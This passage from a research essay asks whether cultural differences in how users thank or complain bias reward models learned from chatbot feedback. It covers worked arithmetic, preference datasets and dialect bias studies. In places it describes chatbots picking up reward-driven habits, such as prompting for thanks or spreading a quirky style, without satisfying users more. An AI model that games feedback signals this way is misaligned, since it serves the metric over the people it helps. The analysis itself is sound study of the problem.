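Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give examples from Indian languages in *VakyArth*. In Punjabi, an elder who tells a younger relative "You look quite thin" is conventionally expressing care, but all five models they tested took it as mockery. A Malayalam speaker accepting a cash gift at a wedding may say "This wasn't necessary", and the models took that as a real refusal. A user who writes "You didn't have to do all that" after a long answer could be thanking the chatbot in the same way.

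These examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Singh and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from surface cues, and none of their five models was among the strongest available. On the other hand, a multiple-choice test is easier than a satisfaction reader's task, because the model is told that there is a hidden meaning to find and sees it among the options. A satisfaction reader using Peng and colleagues' prompt is instructed to choose neutral unless the evidence is strong.

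Some remarks cannot be interpreted from their words alone. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that classifies remarks by politeness strategy, using people's feedback on performances such as recitals. The model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. One speaker had said "It was interesting" after privately giving the performance 0 out of 3. The human annotators knew that score and could see the understatement. The model did not have the score, and someone who did find the performance interesting could have said the same thing.

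Knowing more about a culture helps an automatic reader of satisfaction interpret a phrase that has a fixed meaning there, such as an apology used as thanks. It helps less with "It was interesting", which leaves the speaker's opinion open. Knowing how the same person usually writes might help more. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) found that an automatic judge agreed better with human labels when it had a memory of the user and adjusted for the user's past ratings.

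Saito and colleagues found a similar benefit from comparing a message with the user's previous one, but mainly in English. Their best method of this kind looks for messages that stand out from the rest. Adding the previous message raised its score from 20.0 to 32.8 in English and from 15.9 to 16.7 in Polish, but lowered it from 31.7 to 30.7 in Japanese. In one Polish conversation, a dissatisfied user repeated a request almost word for word, and the method missed it. The samples are too small to show whether the languages really differ, but a cue that works in English still needs testing in other languages before anyone relies on it there.

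### What nobody has measured

No known study reports a satisfaction reader's error rates separately by language or dialect on enough data to compare them. Saito and colleagues come closest, with 152 Polish messages, 192 Japanese and 29 Spanish, but they tested GPT-5.1 only in English. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which uses predicted satisfaction scores for Microsoft's Copilot, covers only English conversations. The personalised benchmark used mainly Chinese conversations and a participant pool skewed towards students, and its paper cautions that the patterns may not hold for other populations.

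A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an automatic reader is equally accurate for every group of users. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports that manual review agreed with the model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. An automatic reader could reach 87% by correctly judging 90% of the messages from a group that writes nine-tenths of them, but only 60% of the messages from everyone else.

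Researchers can check an automatic reader's accuracy by country, as they have done for other labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared a classifier with hand labels for about 50 conversations each from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The classifier, which sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, was right 84% of the time in Nigeria and 94% in India. Samples of 50 are too small to show that the gap is real, but large enough to reveal a reader that fails badly in one country. Satisfaction is harder to check than topic, because an outsider who labels a message by hand may misread it in the same way as the software.

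Emoji reactions and thumbs buttons avoid the problem because the click is the label. The detection rate is 100%, so the recorded rate equals the expression rate. But buttons cannot correct for a group's reserve. If one group taps the heart after 10% of satisfying answers and another after 2%, the log shows that difference, whereas a good automatic reader might have found some of the second group's approval in what its members wrote next.

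## How unequal expression becomes unequal reward

The fourth premise is that training carries unequal expression into a reward model's scores. Whether it does depends partly on arithmetic, which supports the worry about cultural bias only under some conditions. One group may say thanks ten times as often as another without changing which answer scores highest, but under other conditions a fourfold difference is enough to give the highest score to an answer that satisfies fewer people.

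### What a reward model learns from pooled reactions

Some systems record 1 when a user reacts positively to an answer and 0 otherwise, as Meta's did with hearts. In such a system, each group supplies a share π of the records. Its members react positively at rate a when an answer satisfies them and at rate b when it does not. If a satisfaction reader assigns the labels, a accounts for the share of thanks that the reader detects. The chance that answer y satisfies a member of the group is q(y).

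A satisfied member reacts with probability a and an unsatisfied one with probability b, so the group's overall rate of positive signals for answer y is

a q(y) + b[1 − q(y)] = b + (a − b) q(y).

A reward model trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no data learns this rate. If a fraction p of the records for an answer are 1s, the average penalty for predicting r is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), which is smallest when r equals p. When the data comes from several groups and nothing shows the model who is asking, it learns the average over groups:

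r(y) = Σ π[b + (a − b) q(y)].

Training the policy then usually means comparing answers to the same prompt. Peng and colleagues, for example, had their chatbot write eight answers to each prompt and trained it to prefer the one with the highest score to the one with the lowest. For two answers y and z, the difference in score is

r(y) − r(z) = Σ π(a − b)[q(y) − q(z)].

The standalone b cancels because it adds the same amount to both scores. The expression gap, a − b, remains and multiplies the group's preference for one answer over the other. In effect, the gap determines how much weight each member's preference gets.

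### A less satisfying answer that scores higher

The numbers below are invented. Two groups each supply half of the records, and the chatbot can give either a warm or a plain answer.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive signals when satisfied (a) | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| Positive signals when not satisfied (b) | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| Expression gap (a − b) | 0.18 | 0.04 | |
| Satisfied by the warm answer | 80% | 50% | 65% |
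| Satisfied by the plain answer | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Reward for the warm answer | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.097 |
| Reward for the plain answer | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.094 |

The warm answer gets more reward even though the plain answer satisfies more people. Group A has half the users but 82% of the weight (0.18 out of 0.22). Group B prefers the plain answer by 30 percentage points and group A prefers the warm one by 10, so the warm answer gets more reward when group A's gap is more than three times group B's. In this example it is 4.5 times as large.

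Ratios above three are plausible, though nobody has measured one for a chatbot. In the recordings of people at home, English and Italian speakers showed appreciation about seven times as often as speakers of the other languages. This comparison covers only a, because the recordings give no value for b.

Group A doesn't need to be half of the users. In the next table, only group A's share of the records changes.

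| Group A's share | Share of users satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Plain 77%, warm 59% | Plain 0.073, warm 0.070 |
| 50% | Plain 75%, warm 65% | Warm 0.097, plain 0.094 |
| 70% | Plain 73%, warm 71% | Warm 0.124, plain 0.115 |
| 80% | Warm 74%, plain 72% | Warm 0.137, plain 0.125 |

The warm answer satisfies more users only when group A supplies over 75% of the records, but it gets the higher reward whenever that share is over 40%. Between 40% and 75%, the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer that satisfies fewer users. Group A's share is counted in records rather than people, so a few heavy users can change it.

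None of this happens if both groups prefer the same answer, because every term in the sum then has the same sign and positive weights cannot change the sign of the total.

The reversal in the worked case is also narrow. The data are so noisy that it would take about 77,000 records for each answer before the lead of 0.003 was twice its standard error. A reward model can still learn to favor warm answers if they do slightly better across thousands of prompts, because it learns about styles as well as single answers. But other rewards could easily outweigh this lead. If user signals have a weight of 0.3 in the final reward, the warm answer's lead adds only 0.0009, and a slightly better score for correctness would put the plain answer ahead again.

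Even then, the plain answer has less support than it should. It would have led by 0.018 if group B had expressed itself exactly as group A does. If a developer relies on other rewards to correct the order, those rewards must also make up for this lost support.

### Thanking often is not the same as having weight

Under the formula, a group's influence depends on the gap between how often its members say thanks when satisfied and when not. This contradicts the simplest version of the cultural argument, that training favours whoever says thanks most. Suppose members of a very courteous group say thanks after 30% of the answers that satisfy them and 28% of those that don't. Their gap is 0.02, half that of the reserved group B, although they say thanks six times as often when satisfied. Routine thanks carry little information about the answer, so they have little influence on the reward model.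 The groups most at risk of losing influence are those that rarely react and those that react the same way to everything.

A gap can also be negative. If a satisfaction reader classified a group's banter as anger and its weary "thank you" as approval, it might record positive signals more often for answers that failed the group than for answers that pleased it. Training would then move the policy away from what that group likes.

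Complaints also change the weights. If the system scores thanks as 1, silence as 0 and a complaint as −1, the same formula holds with a and b as average scores rather than rates. A group that says thanks for 20% of satisfying answers and complains about 10% of unsatisfying ones has a gap of 0.30. A group that says thanks for 5% and complains about 40% has a gap of 0.45, so it gets more weight.

Each person has their own gap, and a group's gap is the average across its members. If gaps vary widely within each group, but in ways unrelated to what people like in an answer, the variation averages out and the formula holds with each group's average gap. If those averages barely differ between groups, there is little cultural bias. There could still be a bias towards demonstrative people in every group if they share a taste, such as for warm answers.

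### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general theory of cases like this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who gave the feedback or what criterion they were applying. A habit of thanking fits this definition, although the theory is about what people prefer rather than how they show it.

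They show that a model fitted to numerical scores by least squares learns the average score over the hidden context, which they consider a fairly graceful way to handle missing information. The reward r(y) is also an average of this kind, but it averages signals rather than satisfaction. The two averages are guaranteed to rank answers the same way only when every group has the same expression gap.

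Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on comparisons instead ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. This is equivalent to ranking answers by their average position across people's individual rankings, ordered from least favourite to favourite. Stretching one group's scores by any positive factor leaves those positions unchanged, so an annotator's effusiveness cancels when the same annotator judges both answers.

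Suppose every user in the worked case read both answers and chose the one that satisfied them, with ties split evenly. The warm answer would get 55% of group A's choices and 35% of group B's, or 45% overall, so the plain answer would win.

Both judgements must come from the same person. A developer might instead build comparisons from logs, matching one user's reaction to answer y with another user's reaction to answer z and counting the better reaction as a win. If the two users come at random from the whole population and ties are split, y wins with probability

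½ + ½[r(y) − r(z)],

which puts the answers in the same order as the pooled reward. The warm answer would win 50.15% of the time. Pairing the data has then changed its format and left the bias in place.

The distinction also matters for product tests. OpenAI, for instance, looked at both side-by-side choices and thumbs ratings in its trials before release. Adding up thumbs-up ratings weights each group by its expression gap, while side-by-side choices give equal weight to everyone who makes one.

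Giving each user one vote also has a drawback, because it ignores how much each user gains or loses. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant makes the chatbot 1 point less useful to each high-income student and 20 points more useful to each low-income student. If 80% of customers have high incomes, mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 points, yet customers prefer the response without it in four comparisons out of five.

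One defence of unequal weights is that people who care more about an answer may be more likely to react to it, so a system that counts reactions would give strong preferences the extra weight they deserve. This is plausible when the same person thanks a chatbot for help with a thesis but not for a recipe, but much less plausible when comparing cultures. Nothing in the recordings suggests that being passed the salt matters seven times as much to English and Italian speakers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

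They also show that comparisons rank answers by average benefit if the hidden context adds random noise to each answer independently, with the same distribution every time. Passing moods might add noise of this kind, but a difference in taste between groups does not, because it raises one answer and lowers another for the same people. They prove that, in general, no method is guaranteed to recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

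They tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which half the judgements were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question a rater had been asked. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both. This is evidence that pooling two kinds of judgement without labels produces a compromise that neither set of raters asked for. But the experiment tested conflicting criteria and did not vary how readily raters expressed themselves.

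Such mixing can sometimes be detected. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data contained only helpfulness judgements, but 53% when it mixed the two kinds.

### When the prompt gives the group away

The worked case assumes that the reward model cannot tell who is asking. Often it can. A prompt may be in Greek, or use a dialect, and Meta's model and the one built by Peng and colleagues both read earlier turns of the conversation. If these clues identify the group perfectly, the model learns a separate reward for each:

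r(y) = b + (a − b) q(y).

As long as the gap is positive, an answer that satisfies more of the group gets a higher reward. In the example, the plain answer scores 0.042 for group B and the warm one 0.030, which matches the group's preference. If the model can recognise a quiet group, that group's preferred answer still gets the highest reward, however small the gap.

Reward estimates are less precise for the quiet group. Suppose one answer satisfies 80% of a group and another satisfies 70%. For that difference to reach twice its standard error, a developer would need about 3,200 records per answer from group A and about 19,000 from group B. Speakers of a smaller language are likely to supply fewer records, so the model may fall back on what it has learned from everyone else, which would in effect restore the pooled reward.

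When a prompt gives imperfect clues about the user's group, the results fall in between. The share π becomes the probability, given the prompt, that the user belongs to the group. If a prompt makes it 60% likely that the user belongs to group A, the plain answer is still the better choice, but the reward model scores the warm answer higher. The warm answer is the better choice only when group A is more than 75% likely.

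Knowing the group also does not protect scores that developers compare across prompts. Peng and colleagues' reward model is meant to produce scores that are comparable from one prompt to another. They consider this a strength because a developer could then use a single cut-off to remove unacceptable answers to any question. On 948 logged answers held out from training, their model was much better than conventional ones at separating answers that users had liked from those they had disliked.

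When groups express satisfaction unequally, a single cut-off could do a lot of damage. An answer that satisfies every member of group B scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while any answer that satisfies more than a sixth of group A scores higher. A developer who kept only answers scoring above 0.05 would keep some that satisfy only one in five people in group A and throw out every answer written for group B. Developers use predicted reactions to select training data, as Meta did for its AI characters, although no one has reported this particular failure.

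### How the bias comes back

The derivation assumed that both groups receive the same mix of answers. In practice, chatbots adapt to each user and may copy the user's warmth. Creo's logs contained hints of this copying.

Suppose group A gets warm replies 60% of the time and group B 30%, but warmth doesn't affect satisfaction, which is 75% in both groups. Group A then gives positive signals after 15.5% of replies and group B after 4%. Two-thirds of the warm replies went to group A, compared with 36% of the others. Pooling the records gives warm replies a reward of 0.117 and the others 0.082. The warm style appears to be worth over 40% more, only because group A received more of it.

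A reward model that made full use of the prompt would avoid this mistake, since the two styles do equally well within each group. A model that uses the prompt only partly will treat warm replies as the cause of some of group A's thanks, and will then reward warmth on every prompt, including group B's. This error could produce the "bubbly" tone that Meta's heart-trained chatbot developed, but so could a simple liking for cheerful answers.

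Language is the extreme case, because a reply is nearly always in the same language as the prompt. Suppose group A writes and reads one language and group B another. In the data, conversations in group A's language get 11.5 percentage points more positive signals, but almost nothing shows whether the prompt's language or the reply's causes the difference. If the reward model attributes just over a third of the difference to the reply's language, then answering group B in group A's language raises the score by more than 0.04, which is more than the difference in score between an answer that satisfies nobody in group B and one that satisfies everybody.

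A modest number of mismatched examples, with the complaints they provoke, should correct the error. Meta fixed the reward model that favoured English answers to Hindi prompts in roughly this way.

Some answers also draw more reactions without satisfying more people. Suppose ending the plain answer with "Did that help?" raised the share of satisfied users who say thanks from 20% to 30% in group A and from 5% to 6% in group B. The answer's reward would rise from 0.094 to 0.133, with no change in how many people it satisfied. Goodbyes similarly drew hearts on Meta's chatbot. In the formula, a then depends on the answer as well as the group, and the reward model learns to favor answers that draw thanks.

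Even if a reward model distinguishes between the groups, the policy may not. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

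OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. It describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as training examples, and the habit gets stronger.

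By analogy, if a model is rewarded for a style because one group of users tends to thank it for that style, the style could spread to users who never asked for it. The goblin case is good evidence that a reward can change a model's behavior outside the setting where the developer applies it. But it involves a single odd verbal habit and a reward designed for a personality, so we can't use it to estimate how far a cultural preference would spread.

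Training also carries over between languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) used preference data to train an 8-billion-parameter model that covers 23 languages. Preference data in English alone improved the model's performance in other languages, and adding data in a few more languages increased the benefit for those still left out. This mostly helps speakers of languages with little feedback, who benefit from other people's judgements. The experiment measured general performance and did not track whose tastes also carried over.

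### The Croatian story

People who work with AI sometimes say that ChatGPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users gave it so many thumbs-down. *Lost in Translation*, by the translation company Ciklopea, calls this "a popular story from the AI community" without naming a source. It is best treated as an unverified anecdote, but it is a useful test of the arithmetic because a habit of downvoting alone would not produce the result.

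Suppose Croatians press thumbs-down more often than other people do, by the same amount for good answers and bad. This lowers the score of every answer to a Croatian prompt equally, so the differences in score between those answers don't change. This habit would therefore not teach a reward model that recognised the prompt as Croatian to prefer answers in English.

Low scores from Croatian users can train a model to answer them in English only if the reward model attributes those scores to the language of the reply rather than to the user. Suppose Croatian conversations average −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, and English ones average 0. If the reward model attributes the whole difference to the language of the reply, it scores an English reply to a Croatian question 0.08 higher than an equally good Croatian one. The policy must also sometimes answer Croatian prompts in English, or training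 would have no such replies to reinforce.

A cruder training method could have the same effect without a reward model. If developers used old logs to train a model to make every downvoted answer less likely, without comparing it with another answer to the same prompt, they would mostly make Croatian text less likely, because Croatian users had been shown answers in Croatian.

The story also assumes that the users were harsh rather than badly served. Ciklopea gives reason to doubt this, complaining that AI systems blend the South Slavic languages. Its example is a notice about a closed account that begins in Croatian and changes to Serbian Cyrillic mid-sentence. A user who gives that a thumbs-down is reporting a real fault. The proper response would be to improve the Croatian, and a system that switched to English instead would have misused an accurate signal.

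Confirming the story would require records of how often Croatians pressed thumbs-down on answers of known quality and how training used those clicks. Without those records, the story shows one way the fourth premise could be true, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

### Throwing away silence

Dropping silent turns, as Peng and colleagues did with neutral messages, makes a reserved group look harder to please than it is. It can also change which answer scores higher, depending on how readily each group complains, because an answer's score becomes the share of positive signals among the remaining reactions. In the calculation below, both groups are satisfied with 75% of their answers and complain about 40% of the rest. Satisfied members of group A say thanks 20% of the time, satisfied members of group B say it 5% of the time, and nobody says thanks for an unsatisfactory answer.

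| Per 100 answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 15 | 3.75 |
| Complaints | 10 | 10 |
| Silence | 75 | 86.25 |
| Positive share of recorded signals | 60% | 27% |

Removing the silent turns hides the fact that the groups complain equally often, which is a sign that the chatbot may be serving them equally well. The difference in positive shares is harmless when the reward model compares answers for one known group. But if the difference is correlated with a topic, style or language that group B favours, the reward model will treat that feature as a sign of a bad answer.

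The effect on the choice between the warm and plain answers is less obvious. With silence discarded, the expression gap no longer gives the weights. For a group that thanks at rate t when satisfied and complains at rate c when not, the ratio of thanks to complaints is

(t ÷ c) × q(y) ÷ [1 − q(y)].

Thanks from all groups are added together, and so are complaints. With the worked case's satisfaction rates and these rates of thanks and complaint, 40% of the signals about the warm answer are positive, compared with 47% for the plain one, so the plain answer now correctly wins. Group B says little when it is pleased, but it complains as readily as group A, so its dissatisfaction with the warm answer is fully counted.

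Now suppose that group B is reserved in both directions and complains about only 10% of the answers that fail it. The warm answer gets 59% positive signals and the plain one 56%, so the warm answer again wrongly ranks first. Group B gives both kinds of signal a quarter as often as group A, so its opinion counts for much less. But group B is satisfied with 75% of its answers overall, and 60% of its recorded signals are now positive, the same share as group A's. A developer who checked for bias by comparing that share across groups would find nothing wrong.

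## Demographic skew measured in preference data and reward models

The worked examples assumed that groups prefer different answers. Researchers have tested this by asking annotators and survey respondents to judge chatbots' answers. They have also examined finished reward models to see whose language and opinions score well, which is relevant to the fourth premise. Almost none of this work involves users' thanks or complaints, so it provides little evidence about the other three premises.

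### Who supplies the judgements

Some of the best-known preference data came from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models on topics they chose, with some encouragement to discuss personal values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM links each rating to the participant's profile. But only English speakers could take part, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% of participants were white and over 40% were from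 the United States or Britain.

Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a larger dataset in which two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. It covers five countries, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL, which covers 20 countries. They took 100 people per country from an existing survey of values and had language models turn each person's answers into examples of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, producing about 500,000 examples. None of these 2,000 people read a chatbot's reply, so PLURAL records what people value, not how they react to replies.

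*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, which has the largest sample but covers only two countries. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots and chose between them.

| Dataset | People | Where they came from | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Up to four answers, each on a slider |
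| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Four answers, choosing the best |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | United States, Britain | Two chatbots, side by side |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 countries | Survey questions about values |

In the first three datasets, each person judged several answers or chatbots, so a person's habit of marking generously or harshly largely cancels out. These datasets are therefore good evidence about whether groups want different things, but not about whether they express satisfaction differently.

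### How far groups differ, and how far people do

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that participants from different regions ranked chatbots differently. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences could be due to chance.

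Differences in what people talk about could explain some of the remaining disagreement, since a model may be good at recipes and poor at politics. Kirk and colleagues checked this by finding clusters of nearly identical opening messages. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists. People in such clusters still disagreed about the answers.

In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models and found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A developer who balanced feedback only by ethnicity or nationality could therefore still favour young people's preferences.

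In HUMAINE, people aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. Older participants may have seen less difference between the chatbots, or they may have been more reluctant to pick a winner. If they were reluctant, even side-by-side choices give their preferences slightly less weight.

Researchers have found large variation within groups everywhere they have looked for it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, with samples matched to each national population. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose among answers selected to reflect different values. Some answers leaned towards religion and tradition and others towards secular reasoning. Some stressed individual self-expression and others economic and physical security. In all five countries, most people fell near the middle, but a substantial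 share fell into every combination of these values.

A result from PLURAL seems to conflict with this, but small differences on many questions are enough to identify a country, even when the countries overlap heavily on each question. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from, using only that person's survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with each of 50 unrelated statements. Guessing a person's country from one answer would be right 60% of the time, and guessing from all 50 would be right about 92% of the time.

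A chatbot's answer to one request is more like a response to a single survey question than to a whole survey, so a user's country would often be a poor predictor of which answer the user wants. A reward model could still learn a small national difference that recurs across thousands of prompts.

### When one group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people's feedback decides what others get. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. When all 100 were men, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked.

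When only white participants chose the model, the average outcome for the whole sample looked slightly better than under a representative group, but participants who were not white did worse. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have counted this as an improvement. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was the top choice in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

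In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings rather than choosing among finished models, which makes their study the closest available test of the fourth premise. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers that a chatbot without safety filters gave to prompts related to gender. Participants used five-point scales to judge how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful each answer was.

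Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These figures come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. A habit of generous marking could produce such a gap, because each person rated single answers. But general generosity would also raise helpfulness ratings, and Black participants did not rate the answers significantly higher for helpfulness.

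Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on white participants' ratings improved 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, copies trained on women's ratings improved 3.4 points more than those trained on men's.

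Training can therefore carry a difference between groups of raters into what a model writes. The experiment trained the models directly on ratings from a form, without a reward model, so it didn't test users' expressions of thanks or a model that infers satisfaction from them. Agreement within the groups was also limited, ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on toxicity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

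Engineering decisions mattered even more than who the raters were. When several people had rated the same answer, training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. A developer could therefore change how much a minority view influences the model without recruiting new raters.

### Answers that nobody was offered

People can only reward answers they see, so the range of values in those answers limits what preference data can record. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same everyday requests they gave their survey participants, and used another model to judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. By the researchers' measure, this range matched only 41% of the people surveyed. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned towards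 tradition and security when they answered in Hindi.

Researchers usually collect preference data by drawing several answers from a model at random and asking which is best. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised that rate to 60%.

The researchers used a language model to pick whichever answer came closer to a particular set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained two Llama models on those choices. Training on randomly drawn answers made the models hardly any better at expressing the chosen values, while models trained on deliberately varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

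This is also a problem for learning from users, and probably a bigger one, because a chatbot normally shows one answer at a time. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if the chatbot never writes one, they can't thank it for doing so. Part of the skew in what a reward model learns may therefore come from the chatbot's narrow output, and that part would remain even if every group expressed satisfaction equally.

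### African American Language in reward models

Reward models also have to score text in varieties of English that are rare in their training data. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, ran a dialect classifier over the public datasets behind 13 reward models. The average score for African American Language (AAL) in these datasets was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in AAL.

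They then tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They ran it in the original mainstream English and again after software converted the prompts and answers into AAL. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured the answer "1234" when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

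The researchers also compared scores for the same answer written in African American Language (AAL) and in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAL, so training with these reward models would encourage a chatbot to answer AAL prompts in mainstream English.

The results changed on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets in AAL with rewrites in mainstream English. Six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts are unlike what reward models normally score, since they are not answers to prompts. But they are real AAL, which the converted texts only approximate.

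The conversion software applies fixed rules to grammar and spelling. AAL speakers had found that such rules mostly preserve meaning, but in one check they rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The rules turned "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which would confuse any reader. The dialect classifier gave the converted answers an average AAL score of 0.10, barely above the 0.06 for the originals. The reward models may therefore have penalised strange text more than they penalised AAL.

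Even flawless conversion would leave out most of what matters for the cultural argument. Conversion rules change a sentence's spelling and grammar, but they can't show what AAL speakers would have asked, how they would thank or complain, or which answer they would prefer. Mire and colleagues had to assume that the answer preferred before conversion was still preferred afterward, so their test measures only whether a reward model still scores that answer higher when the wording changes.

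Speakers of African American Language (AAL) may not want a chatbot to answer in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. Reward models' preference for answers in mainstream English could partly match what these users want, but the models' lower accuracy on AAL text could not.

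### An unstable preference

Ten newer reward models gave less consistent results. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had the models score the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once in AAL. Averaged over the ten models, scores for algorithm problems were 0.43 higher in mainstream English, while scores in AAL were 0.08 higher for logic problems and 0.14 higher for planning problems. Mathematics problems showed no clear difference. All the effects were small, at no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

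The direction of the bias could also change with the underlying model's training. One reward model built on the base version of Llama favoured mainstream English by 0.41, while another from the same developer, built on a version trained to follow instructions, favoured AAL by 0.19.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". Those that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Elle concludes that the reward models do not simply penalise dialect words, and that context determines the score. The test can't show that the models favour dialect, because the words also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" would be an odd answer to that prompt in any variety of English.

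A difference in design helps reconcile *Rejected Dialects* with *The Dialect Tax*. Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answers, whereas Elle's test with whole problems changed only the dialect of the question. When training compares two answers to the same question, anything the question adds to both scores cancels, just as a group's rate of thanks after unsatisfying answers cancelled in the formula. Elle's gaps would therefore do harm mainly when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance to discard every answer below a cut-off. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more serious for ordinary training because it changes which answer scores higher.

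The two studies are good evidence that dialect affects reward models' scores, but weak evidence that reward models generally score AAL lower. The effect depends on the model, the task and how the researchers produced the text. Neither study used reward models known to have learned from users' reactions. If developers trained reward models on such reactions, AAL speakers would face a further risk, because software that detects toxicity or anger already tends to misjudge their writing.

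### What survives into the chatbot

A bias in a reward model affects users only if it carries over to the chatbot, and one early study found a case where it did not. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models from before, during and after the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

One study had Starling, an open reward model, score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries filled in as the answer. Starling's ranking closely followed American opinion, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries that a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans also covered. But the chatbot trained with Starling ranked countries much like other models built on Mistral, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's.

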